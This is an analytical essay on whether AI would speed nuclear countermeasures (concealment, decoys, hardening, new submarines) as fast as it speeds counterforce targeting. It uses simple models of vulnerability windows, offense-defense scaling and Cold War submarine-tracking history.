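# Would defenders' AI speed up nuclear countermeasures as fast as attackers' AI speeds up counterforce?

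## Nuclear retaliation, attempts to disarm it, and the two speeds compared

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking, or from some other grave move, by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if the threatening state has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Striking first is suicidal when both rivals have this capability, but if one lacks it, the other has a reason to strike first, or at least to threaten to. Counterforce means finding and destroying an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them.

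A state's ability to retaliate depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack, which can be very different from how many it owns. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, notes that Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match the Russian arsenal. Surviving weapons also limit what a stronger state can demand. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage where Moscow cares enough to risk nuclear escalation.

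Artificial intelligence may help one state locate and destroy another's nuclear weapons sooner, and it may help the other state hide, harden, multiply or replace them sooner. The attacker is the state trying to gain the ability to disarm a nuclear rival, and the defender is the state trying to keep its retaliatory force usable. One state can be both. The United States is an attacker when it improves the sensors that could track Chinese launchers and a defender when it makes its own submarines quieter.

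When people discuss missile defence, they usually reverse the meanings of "attacker" and "defender". Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most experts see missile defence as "tilted against the defender", meaning the state with the interceptors. In the terms just given, that state is the attacker, because interceptors that stop a retaliatory salvo help to disarm the rival that fired it.

### The forces and how each survives

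In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name hardening, concealment and redundancy as three ways to protect nuclear weapons from a first strike. Each kind of force relies on a different mix of the three.

A missile silo is a reinforced underground shaft in a known position. Only a very close hit can destroy it, and its missile can launch soon after an order. Hardening protects silos much less than it once did. Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Silo-based missiles therefore depend more on launching quickly. A state that keeps its missiles on high alert can fire them when its sensors detect an attack (launch on warning) or when the first warheads land (launch under attack). Kristensen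 and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles of all kinds, nearly all of them Russian or American.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile. It is easy to destroy once found, so it survives by moving and hiding. Crews can drive it in short bursts, at night or under cloud, between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and stretches of netting. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers. The United States has none, which Winter-Levy attributed to how Americans would react to nuclear missiles on their roads.

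SSBNs, nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, hide in the ocean, and most analysts regard them as the safest of these weapons. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation. Only low-frequency sound travels far through it, but the ocean is noisy and engineers have spent decades making submarines quiet. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater because neither crew has heard the other.

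Bombers are the most exposed while on the ground. They survive by spreading over several bases and taking off before an attack arrives. A government can also call them back, which it cannot do with a missile.

All of these forces need an order to fire, so the command network is a target too. The American network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, fixed and mobile command posts and radio links. Redundancy protects most of it, and some bunkers lie about 700 metres down, deep enough to withstand a direct nuclear hit. Some states have also prepared for the complete failure of their own command networks. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership was destroyed.

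States differ widely in how much they rely on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the United States deploys about 1,770 warheads: roughly 970 on submarines, 400 on land-based missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe. More than half are on submarines, and Britain's whole force is submarine-based, so an AI breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt these two countries most. Russia and China would be hurt by a breakthrough in finding mobile missile launchers, which would not affect the American force.

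### The attacker's tasks and the defender's answers

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find the rival's weapons, strike them before they fire, disrupt the command network and intercept whatever gets through. Pimpale (2026) stresses in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the attacker has to manage all of this at once. A countermeasure is any change in equipment, deployment or procedure by which the defender restores its ability to retaliate.

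| The attacker's task | How AI may help the attacker | The defender's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Find launchers and submarines | Sifting satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar data faster than analysts can | Concealment: netting, tunnels, quieter submarines, fewer radio signals. Deception: dummy launchers, false submarine sounds, corrupted training data |
| Strike in time | Smaller areas to search and hit; cheaper and more accurate missiles | Hardening, larger numbers, faster movement, higher alert |
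| Disrupt command | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Duplicate networks, non-digital channels, faster repair of flaws, instructions issued in advance |
| Intercept the survivors | Telling warheads from decoys; cheaper interceptors | Penetration aids (decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past missile defences), larger salvos, new delivery systems |

The countermeasures differ enormously in cost, in how long they take and in how much technology they need. Concealment and deception can be crude. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani gives examples such as nets over roads and vehicles built to look like launchers. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, describe how Hong Kong protesters dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers in 2019, and ask why an army could not do something similar to protect its mobile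 missiles. The example shows that simple tools can sometimes defeat a far more sophisticated sensor, but it proves little about nuclear forces, because a street camera is much easier to defeat than a constellation of radar satellites.

Building more warheads and launchers takes longer. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year before, and think it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. New delivery systems tend to take longer still. In October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, Russia tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. The missile is probably still years from service.

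Changes of alert are the quickest response, because a government can make some of them by decree. A defender that fears for its missiles can adopt launch on warning, or authorize field commanders in advance to fire if an attack cuts them off from the capital. Trinkunas and Lin list both among the likely reactions to new threats, and both make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. A defender can nearly always respond quickly in some way, but the safer responses may be slower, which complicates the question of whether it is "keeping up".

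The attacker's problem is harder in one respect. A single SSBN can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that misses one may fail, whereas the defender can lose most of its force and still retaliate. How much this protects the defender is a long-running dispute, which Winter-Levy summarised for 80,000 Hours. Most academic theorists hold that an attacker gains nothing meaningful by destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal, because the remaining tenth would still devastate it. US policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty. If the theorists are right, a defender can fall a long way behind before deterrence suffers, but on the damage-limitation view deterrence starts to weaken much sooner.

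### The two speeds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy reduced the question to two speeds. One is how fast, in calendar months or years, AI progresses and produces an advantage. The other is how fast the states whose arsenals are threatened adapt. If the first is faster, a vulnerability window opens in which the attacker's improvement is in service but the defender's countermeasure is not.

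Each of these speeds depends on several delays. For the attacker, better AI has to appear, and then the military has to turn it into something that works, which involves testing, new doctrine and a good deal of bureaucracy. For the defender, the recognition lag is the time between the attacker's gaining a capability (or visibly starting to build it) and the defender's learning of it. The response time runs from then until the defender fields a working countermeasure. AI could shorten any of these delays, but there is no reason to expect it to shorten them all by the same factor. Even without astonishing AI, a window can open if the defender's government takes ten years to react.

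The length of the recognition lag depends on what the attacker builds. Sensors spread across an ocean floor, or thousands of interceptors in orbit, are visible long before they are ready. Software that extracts launcher positions from images the attacker already collects may be invisible, as Winter-Levy pointed out. Even superb AI for designing countermeasures doesn't help a defender until the defender knows, or at least suspects, that it needs a countermeasure.

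### Equal AI, lagging AI, almost no AI

Whether AI would help the defender as much as the attacker depends on who has the AI, and writers on the subject often assume different cases.

Suppose first that both sides have AI of about the same quality. Gottemoeller expects something close to this among the leading nuclear powers. In 2021 she predicted that they would stay close to one another in sensing technology and would all lose the concealment of their retaliatory forces at roughly the same time, in 20 or 25 years, a condition she calls "transparency parity". She also argues that new technologies will help the defender as much as the attacker, for example through better decoys and concealment. These claims are hard to reconcile, because technology that exposed everyone's forces would have helped attackers find them more than it helped defenders hide them.

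Pimpale considers the case where the defender's AI lags, and bases his argument on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending. In his illustration, a retaliatory missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the state building interceptors loses the arms race. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000 while the lagging state's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would reverse. That example assumes a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

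Finally, the defender may have almost no useful AI. There is then almost no acceleration on its side to compare, and the question is whether its unaided response is quick enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think such a state could still use many countermeasures because they require so little technology. In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press are more pessimistic about weaker countries, expecting the strongest states to keep survivable forces while those with small arsenals struggle to do so. North Korea, with an estimated 60 warheads, has fewer things to hide than Russia, but it can also tolerate far fewer losses.

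### Designing a weapon and fielding it

Deterrence depends on which sensors, decoys and missiles are in service, while much of the optimism and alarm about AI concerns how soon engineers or software could design workable ones. Recent nuclear programmes show how long it can take to get from design to service. Kristensen and Korda report that the first operational date of Sentinel, the new American land-based missile, has slipped by at least four years, and that the programme will cost about 81 percent more than planned. The Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late. Russia's Sarmat heavy missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 damaged its launch site.

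AI might have prevented some of these problems. Sentinel's trouble came partly from poor forecasting of costs and requirements, which is desk work. AI would probably have helped less with the sanctions and the competing demands of the war in Ukraine that have delayed Russian modernization.

Slow fielding also hampers the attacker whenever its plan depends on satellites, interceptors or underwater drones. The defender is worst off when the attacker's improvement is a software update to existing sensors and the only good countermeasure is a new class of submarine. Conversely, an attacker may spend a decade on a satellite constellation and find that the defender has countered it with tunnels and dummy vehicles.

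### Why the evidence is indirect

No nuclear-armed state has ever tried to disarm another. The closest recent event was the May 2025 conflict, when India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. An attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. It cannot practise on all of a rival's submarines at once, and testing malware on the rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. It has to rely on simulations, and their accuracy is limited by what it knows about some of the best-guarded systems in the world.

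Most of the rest is secret. An attacker that could track a rival's launchers would have strong reason to hide it, because disclosure would prompt a countermeasure. A defender has the same reason to hide its weak points. Public information is also shrinking. Kristensen and colleagues count 328 on-site inspections and 25,017 notifications between Russia and the United States under New START before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

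That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence, each with its own limits. Theory can show when equal acceleration would narrow a vulnerability window, but not whether those conditions hold. Cold War cases provide actual dates for threats and responses, all from before modern AI. Models of the search for mobile missiles, technical assessments of submarine detection and engineering studies of missile defence can estimate what equipment might achieve, usually from unclassified inputs. Experiments that test recognition software against camouflage and decoys measure actual performance, though never against a nuclear force trying to survive. Observed speed-ups in programming, cyber operations, construction and the war in Ukraine show how fast organisations adapt when they must, but mistakes in those fields are far less serious than nuclear ones. Scenario analyses combine this evidence, and their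 results depend heavily on the AI lead they assume, meaning the time by which one state's usable AI is ahead of another's.

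## Theory: what happens when both sides design faster

If two rivals have equally good AI and both use it to design equipment faster, their delays rarely shrink together and leave the balance unchanged. This is because the defender usually starts later than the attacker, and design is only part of what either side has to do.

### Dates and windows

The length of a vulnerability window is

window = recognition date + response time − attacker's fielding date

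where the recognition date is the day on which the defender learns of the threat. A negative result means that the countermeasure is ready early, so no window opens and its length counts as zero.

In this example, an attacker builds visible hardware, such as a constellation of radar satellites. (The numbers here and in the software example that follows are invented.) The attacker designs for four years and builds for four, so the satellites enter service at the end of year 8. The defender notices one year into building, at the end of year 5, then designs a countermeasure for two years and builds it for two. It is ready at the end of year 9, which gives the attacker a one-year window. If AI makes design four times faster on both sides and changes nothing else, the attacker designs for one year, builds for four and finishes at the end of year 5. The defender notices at the end of year 2, designs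 for half a year, builds for two years and is ready six months before the satellites are.

The result is different for hidden software. Suppose the attacker spends two years designing a program that picks out launchers in images it already collects, and half a year deploying it. The defender learns of the program a year after deployment, then spends one year designing a countermeasure and one year building it. The window lasts three years. If both sides design four times faster, the attacker deploys after one year, the defender learns of the program after two, and the countermeasure is ready after 3.25, so the window shrinks to 2.25 years.

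| Invented case | Attacker fields (year) | Defender learns (year) | Countermeasure ready (year) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible hardware, no AI | 8 | 5 | 9 | 1 year |
| Visible hardware, design four times faster | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | None; ready half a year early |
| Hidden software, no AI | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3 years |
| Hidden software, design four times faster | 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 2.25 years |

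So the hidden-software window also gets shorter in years, but the attacker's cycle, the time it needs to design and deploy one improvement, shrinks much more, from 2.5 years to 1. As a result, the window grows from 1.2 attacker cycles to 2.25. This ratio is the average number of improvements that are in service and unanswered, if the attacker starts each improvement as soon as it has deployed the last one and the defender works on several countermeasures in parallel. How much that matters depends on whether each improvement needs its own countermeasure. Tunnels might defeat three successive programs for reading satellite images, whereas a paint that confuses one program may do nothing against its successor.

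The difference between the two cases comes from what happens after the attacker finishes designing. In both, the defender learns of the threat only after that point, so the attacker's design time doesn't affect the length of the window. With satellites, the attacker still needs three years to build, and the defender can use that time. With software, the program has already been in service for a year when the defender learns of it, and the defender needs another year to build a countermeasure. AI shortens neither of these years, so the software window cannot fall below two years however fast design becomes.

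This also means that an attacker with better AI than its rival doesn't automatically get longer windows. If only the attacker designs four times faster, the satellite window stays at one year and the software window at three years. But the attacker gets its improvements earlier and more often, and that is the effect to look for when testing the claim that the side with better AI iterates faster.

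Equal acceleration can also open a window that would not exist without AI. Suppose a defender's spy discovers a software project on its first day. The attacker needs four years to design the software and half a year to deploy it, while the defender needs one year to design a countermeasure and three to build it. Without AI, the defender is ready half a year early. If AI makes both sides' design four times faster, the attacker finishes after 1.5 years and the defender after 3.25, which leaves a window of 1.75 years. In general, equally faster design helps whichever side has more design work left on the recognition date. A defender with excellent intelligence but slow factories can therefore lose much of the benefit of its early warning.

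The analysis above uses the true dates, which neither government knows. A defender that merely suspects hidden software can't tell whether a window is open, and may raise its alert level anyway. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. He stresses that it is still early and the conclusion is uncertain. If he is right, a defender's fear that a window is open can be dangerous even when the fear is mistaken.

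### Why the same AI does not speed up both programmes equally

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a calculation that can run in parallel. The same reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

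If design takes up 40 percent of a weapons programme's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole programme becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times faster. Even instantaneous design would only raise that to about 1.7, because the other 60 percent of the work would take as long as before.

In the satellite example, design was half of the attacker's eight years and half of the defender's four, so each side finished 1.6 times faster. In the software example, design was 80 percent of the attacker's programme, which became 2.5 times faster. Design was only a third of the three years between the attacker's deployment and the defender's countermeasure, so that interval shrank by a factor of 1.33. The attacker gained more from the same AI because design made up a larger share of its work.

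This suggests a rough way to rank countermeasures by how much AI would speed them up. AI would help most with new decoy software or a new schedule for moving launchers, because most of that work is design. It would help less with tunnels, which mostly require digging, and submarines, which mostly require shipbuilding and trials. Changing alert status requires little design or construction, so AI would hardly affect its timing.

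The result of Amdahl's law depends on the share of total time assigned to each stage, and AI could change those shares. It might design equipment that is easier to manufacture, or replace some physical tests with simulations. It might also produce so many designs that they queue for the same test range, making the later stages take longer. Finding out which effect would dominate requires measured speed-ups from real organisations.

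### Destroying all of them

The window formula measures how long an attacker's improvement goes unanswered, but not whether the improvement is good enough to disarm anyone. An attacker that has fielded an improvement may still be far from able to do that.

If the attacker has an independent probability *p* of destroying each of the defender's *N* mobile launchers before it fires, the chance of destroying all of them is *p* to the power *N*. Against 50 launchers, a 95 percent chance against each gives only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all, and a 99 percent chance against each gives about 61 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker needs about a 99.8 percent chance against each.

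These figures are usually reassuring for the defender, but they also show how fast its position can worsen. Raising the attacker's success rate per launcher from 95 to 99 percent makes complete success about eight times likelier. To bring the chance of complete success back down to 8 percent just by adding launchers, the defender would need 250 instead of 50. A concealment measure that returned the attacker to 95 percent per launcher would do the same with the original 50. If AI speeds up the design of concealment but not factory production, building more launchers will be the slower remedy.

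The reassurance also depends on how strictly one defines success. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it has about a 96 percent chance of leaving no more than five of the 50. Theorists who think a handful of surviving missiles is enough to deter would still be reassured, but an attacker that believes in damage limitation might see that outcome as close to success.

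The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers in one country share designs, training, radio procedures and a command network. If the attacker discovers that every launcher emits a recognisable signal before it moves, its success against all 50 depends on that signal. In the extreme case, using the signal has a 95 percent chance of working against all 50 launchers and a 5 percent chance of working against none. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still 2.5, but the attacker's chance of destroying the whole force rises from 8 percent to 95 percent.

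The same dependence makes failure catastrophic for the attacker. If launchers survive independently, the attacker will probably face a few of them, but if the whole strike depends on one method and that method fails, it faces all 50. Since the attacker can't rehearse the strike, it may have trouble telling a method with a 95 percent chance of working from one with a 70 percent chance. I would not expect most leaders to take that gamble lightly, but we can't calculate from theory how reckless or desperate a leader might be.

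The defender should therefore avoid shared weaknesses. Giving launchers different vehicles, routines and radio equipment brings the independence assumption closer to the truth. Adding submarines brings it closer still, because a method that exposes trucks is unlikely to expose submarines. This variety takes years to build, and a small nuclear power may not be able to afford it.

### When both sides put in more

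AI may give both states more of everything, including sensors, decoys and hours spent looking for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides' investments grow together. They start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by the two sides. They then raise both investments while keeping their ratio fixed.

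Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall along half of the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so extending it to the whole border far more than doubles its value. They suggest that France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of its cost, might have worked much better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

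Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If each side finds flaws at random, the attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds two, the attacker expects 2 × 0.8, or 1.6 zero days. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Growth on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

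They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- Full protection of any one point makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- One successful attack on one point gives the attacker some success overall.

Software in a nuclear command network fits these conditions fairly well, except perhaps the last, because the American network has so much redundancy that a single zero day would hardly silence it. The zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but real software gains them with every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders have the long-run advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

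In the zero-day model, two sides using similar automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two teams of humans would. This favours the defender, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. A similar effect might shorten the recognition lag for launchers. A defender with AI like the attacker's could run it on images of its own forces and learn what gives them away before any spy reports that the attacker has done so. In the software example, if the defender learned of the weakness on the day the attacker deployed its program, rather than a year later, the window would shrink from 2.25 years to 1.25. But the defender would also need similar sensors, and an attacker may have years of images and signals that the defender has never seen.

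**Missile defence.** For missiles, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a different pattern. They consider a warship that tries to shoot down incoming missiles. In a nuclear exchange, the side firing at the ship corresponds to the retaliating state. If that state fires *M* missiles, its opponent fires *I* interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is

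*M* × (1 − *P*)^(*I*/*M*)

Suppose 100 missiles face 200 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of a hit (these numbers are also invented). About nine missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles and 2,000 interceptors, about 90 do. Growth in equal proportion therefore helps the retaliating state, and it keeps helping unless the sky can be filled with enough interceptors to block every path without their getting in one another's way, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt.

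That result holds only if the ratio of interceptors to missiles and the quality of the interceptors stay the same. Against 100 missiles, 400 interceptors of the same quality would let fewer than one through on average, as would 200 with hit probabilities a little above 90 percent. The scaling argument therefore does not refute Pimpale's worry that AI will make interceptors cheap. Defending a warship against cruise missiles is also very different from defending a country against nuclear warheads and decoys.

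Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss mobile launchers, and their main result does not apply to them without changes. In their model, one gap in the defense gives the attacker some success, whereas when an attacker tries to disarm a nuclear rival, one missed launcher gives the defender some success.

The model can still be used with the roles exchanged, so that the side searching for launchers has to cover everything and the side hiding them looks for gaps. While sensors are scarce, growth on both sides helps the hider, who can add launchers and spread them over unwatched places. Once sensors cover every possible hiding place all the time, no gaps remain and further growth helps the searcher. On this reading, equal growth would help the defender first and the attacker in the end, the reverse of the usual summary of OD-scaling.

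But the reversed result depends on its own version of the first condition, which is that an attacker watching a hiding place will find and destroy the launcher in it. Netting, tunnels and dummy vehicles are all meant to prevent that. If they work, an attacker can watch a whole country continuously and still not know where to aim.

The scaling model has two main limitations in either form. First, it has only one round, in which both sides apply all their investments at once, so it leaves out recognition lag and response time. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would leave the basic patterns intact, but had not examined this in depth. Second, the model covers adding more of the same equipment. They recognise that technology can instead change how well a given investment works, as a new kind of sensor or decoy would. Faster design would probably affect nuclear forces mainly in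 that way.

### Can the hider use AI better than the finder?

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, has made the best-known case that AI will favour hiding. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he argues that some limits on finding things will survive any improvement in AI, and that AI will make deception much better. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, the first argument rests on the general problem of reasoning under uncertainty, which Geist thinks makes total awareness impossible. For the second argument, Geist coined the term "fog-of-war machine" for a system that combines faked images, false signals, radar deception and other tricks.

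*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think superintelligent AI could give a great power an opportunity for a disarming strike. If Geist is right, AI might instead preserve deterrence by making such a strike less reliable.

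RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2025) examines the contest between hiding and finding, and Burdette and colleagues (2026) cover it alongside three others in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They recommend that the US military look for ways to exploit mass and deception. Their fog-of-war machine, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, is software that manages a campaign of deception. It would direct physical and electronic decoys, time movements for the gaps between satellite passes, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on gifted amateurs. RAND's researchers think AI could let armies practice deception systematically and all the time.

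The RAND analysis gives more detail about the mechanism, but it doesn't independently confirm Geist's argument, since he works at RAND and the central concept comes from his book. The mechanism has two parts, which deserve different amounts of confidence.

Information fusion means combining reports from many sensors into a single picture. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team argues that extra computing power cannot guarantee a timely answer because information fusion is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time.

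Matching vehicles between satellite images illustrates this. If ten identical trucks appear in one image and ten in the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up, but a standard algorithm finds the best pairing almost instantly. With three images, if the software has to judge each truck's whole path across all three, the general problem becomes NP-hard. Each extra truck or image then greatly increases the number of possible sets of paths.

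NP-hardness is a weaker protection than it sounds. It concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and many real cases are easier. Delivery companies find very good routes for thousands of stops, although finding the best route is NP-hard. Better AI could also discover better shortcuts. The defender would have to arrange its forces so that the attacker's particular problem was difficult, and would have trouble confirming that it had succeeded. But a delivery company can accept a route that is 1 percent too long, while an attacker who is wrong about one launcher in a hundred has only the 61 percent chance calculated above against a force of 50. I find the NP-hardness argument persuasive as a warning against promises of perfect knowledge, but it doesn't show that any actual arsenal is safe.

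The other part of the argument, about missing information, is stronger. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team notes that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If a launcher and a dummy produce exactly the same readings in every sensor, no software can tell them apart, whoever wrote it and however fast it runs. This is true even for problems that need very little computation, such as choosing between two trucks.

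A decoy has to fool every sensor the attacker uses. A dummy that looks right from above may be too cool in infrared, too light to leave proper tracks, or missing the expected guards and fuel trucks, and an attacker with several kinds of sensor can look for such mismatches. A 2022 RAND report examined adversarial attacks, which are alterations designed to make recognition software misread sensor data. It found that attacks designed to hide objects were a smaller threat to US military systems than academic papers implied, because they required a lot of knowledge about the recognition system and were often impractical outside the laboratory. Combining different kinds of sensors reduced the threat further.

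This counts against one sophisticated form of hiding, but much less against hiding in general. The same RAND report found that there were often cheaper, more practical and more effective techniques that did not exploit an algorithm's quirks. A defender can hide a launcher under a solid roof without knowing anything about the software that reads the images. Geist's case is therefore strongest for crude, physical deception, which is also where AI-driven design adds least.

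Another difficulty is that cheap machines help both sides. In the RAND team's comparison, ScienceBlog reports, a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. The team argues that AI will favour larger and cheaper forces, using a classic model of attrition in which a threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality. A defender could spend the savings on decoys, while an attacker could spend them on drones that fly low over launchers' hiding places and look under the netting. The better investment depends on geography, air defences and the number of decoys each drone has to check.

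Geist's argument has some historical support, though less than it might seem. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), an essay first published on the defence website War on the Rocks, describes confident predictions from two decades earlier that US forces would soon be able to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. This did not happen, even though information technology advanced enormously. The essay concludes that the belief that finders had an advantage over hiders owed more to wishful thinking than to evidence. But most of those two decades came before modern machine learning, so the predictions may have been premature rather than wrong.

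The RAND research is also mainly about conventional war, where a deception that lasts a week may win a battle. A nuclear defender has to maintain its deception for decades while the attacker watches, compares and chooses when to strike. Dummies that never go in for maintenance, or crews that behave differently around real launchers, may reveal which launchers are real after enough years of observation. But the defender needs only some of its launchers to stay hidden.

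Continuous deception would also change the timing of the contest. A defender that hides its launchers behind constantly changing decoys does not wait to learn of a particular threat before responding. If the decoys also defeat the attacker's next program, the countermeasure is in service before the threat and no window opens. But the defender gets no signal when the decoys stop working, because an attacker that has learned to see through them will keep acting as though it had not. The defender is then back in the hidden-software case, and its confidence in the decoys may lengthen the recognition lag.

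## Historical cases: how long past countermeasures took

Four contests between nuclear powers since the 1960s provide real dates for countermeasures, whereas theory can only use invented ones. The real dates are usually ambiguous, because governments rarely announce when they learned that their weapons were vulnerable, and a missile that enters service after a threat appears may have been in design before then.

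### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying SOSUS, a network of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed. It exploited a layer of the ocean in which sound travels for hundreds of miles with little loss, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015). According to *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), SOSUS first detected a Soviet nuclear submarine in July 1962, when an array off Barbados picked up one crossing the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so boats from the western Soviet Union had to cross that gap to threaten the United States. SOSUS gave only a rough position. An American attack submarine, built to hunt other vessels, would then find the Soviet boat and follow it, sometimes for its whole patrol. The Yankee class of Soviet SSBNs, which began to deploy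 in 1968, was vulnerable to this tracking almost from the start.

Around the same time, a US Navy communications specialist named John Walker volunteered to spy for the KGB. According to USNI News (2014), some of the first documents he handed over were about American submarines. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *The Cold War* says that he spied from 1968 until his arrest in 1985 and that his ring helped Soviet intelligence learn of SOSUS and its success.

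If Moscow understood in 1968 how exposed its submarines were, the recognition lag was about six years. It may have been longer, because the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported only that US intelligence officials suspected the Walker ring of having revealed the problem. Even if Moscow knew, behaviour at sea did not change quickly. In 1978, ten years after Walker began spying, the American submarine Batfish followed a Yankee for 44 days without a break. An article reprinted by the Submarine Force Museum says the Soviet crew often used active sonar, which gives away a submarine's position, and manoeuvred on a rigid schedule. This suggests the crew did not expect to be followed. Perhaps the KGB guarded its source too closely to warn captains. Batfish's captain was sure that Soviet crews would have changed their habits in a war.

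The first major countermeasure was the Delta class, which entered service in 1973, five years after Walker began spying and 11 years after the Barbados detection. Its missiles could fly 3,500 to 4,500 miles, far enough to hit the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The rest of the Soviet navy could protect the Deltas there, in areas that Western analysts called bastions. Five years would be very quick for a new missile and a new submarine, so Soviet designers had probably started earlier. Moscow may also have wanted the longer range for other reasons. An article from the Naval Submarine League argued that analysts should re-examine how they had concluded the Soviets were retreating to bastions. The 11-year total is more certain than its split into recognition lag and response time, because it does not depend on when Moscow learned of the threat.

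Even then, Soviet missile submarines became harder to track only gradually, because Yankees went on patrolling the Atlantic for years and the United States adapted to the Deltas. Long and Green describe ships towing long sonar arrays near the bastions, seabed sensors that the navy could lay at short notice, and attack submarines that tried to detect Deltas as they left port. But sonar has a shorter range in shallow coastal water, and Cote reports that nearly all unclassified assessments expressed doubt that the navy could hunt successfully in the bastions.

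An attacker can also be slow to notice a countermeasure. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes says that the Soviet navy began protecting a reserve of missile submarines in 1973 and that US intelligence recognised this about eight years late. A prize-winning 1984 essay, discussed in U.S. Naval Institute (1985), still called the bastions, the defended waters where these submarines operated, an "emerging" change. For much of that time, the US Navy's plans assumed the wrong mission for the Soviet fleet.

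Quieter submarines took the Soviets longer than the Delta did. Cote writes that the US Navy had expected a serious Soviet quieting effort for 20 years before one became obvious. The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine quiet enough to surprise the US Navy, and the Akula of the mid-1980s was nearly as quiet as American submarines. Counting from 1968, the Soviets took ten years to reach the Victor III and about 17 to reach the Akula. Both were attack submarines, and Soviet SSBNs remained noisier.

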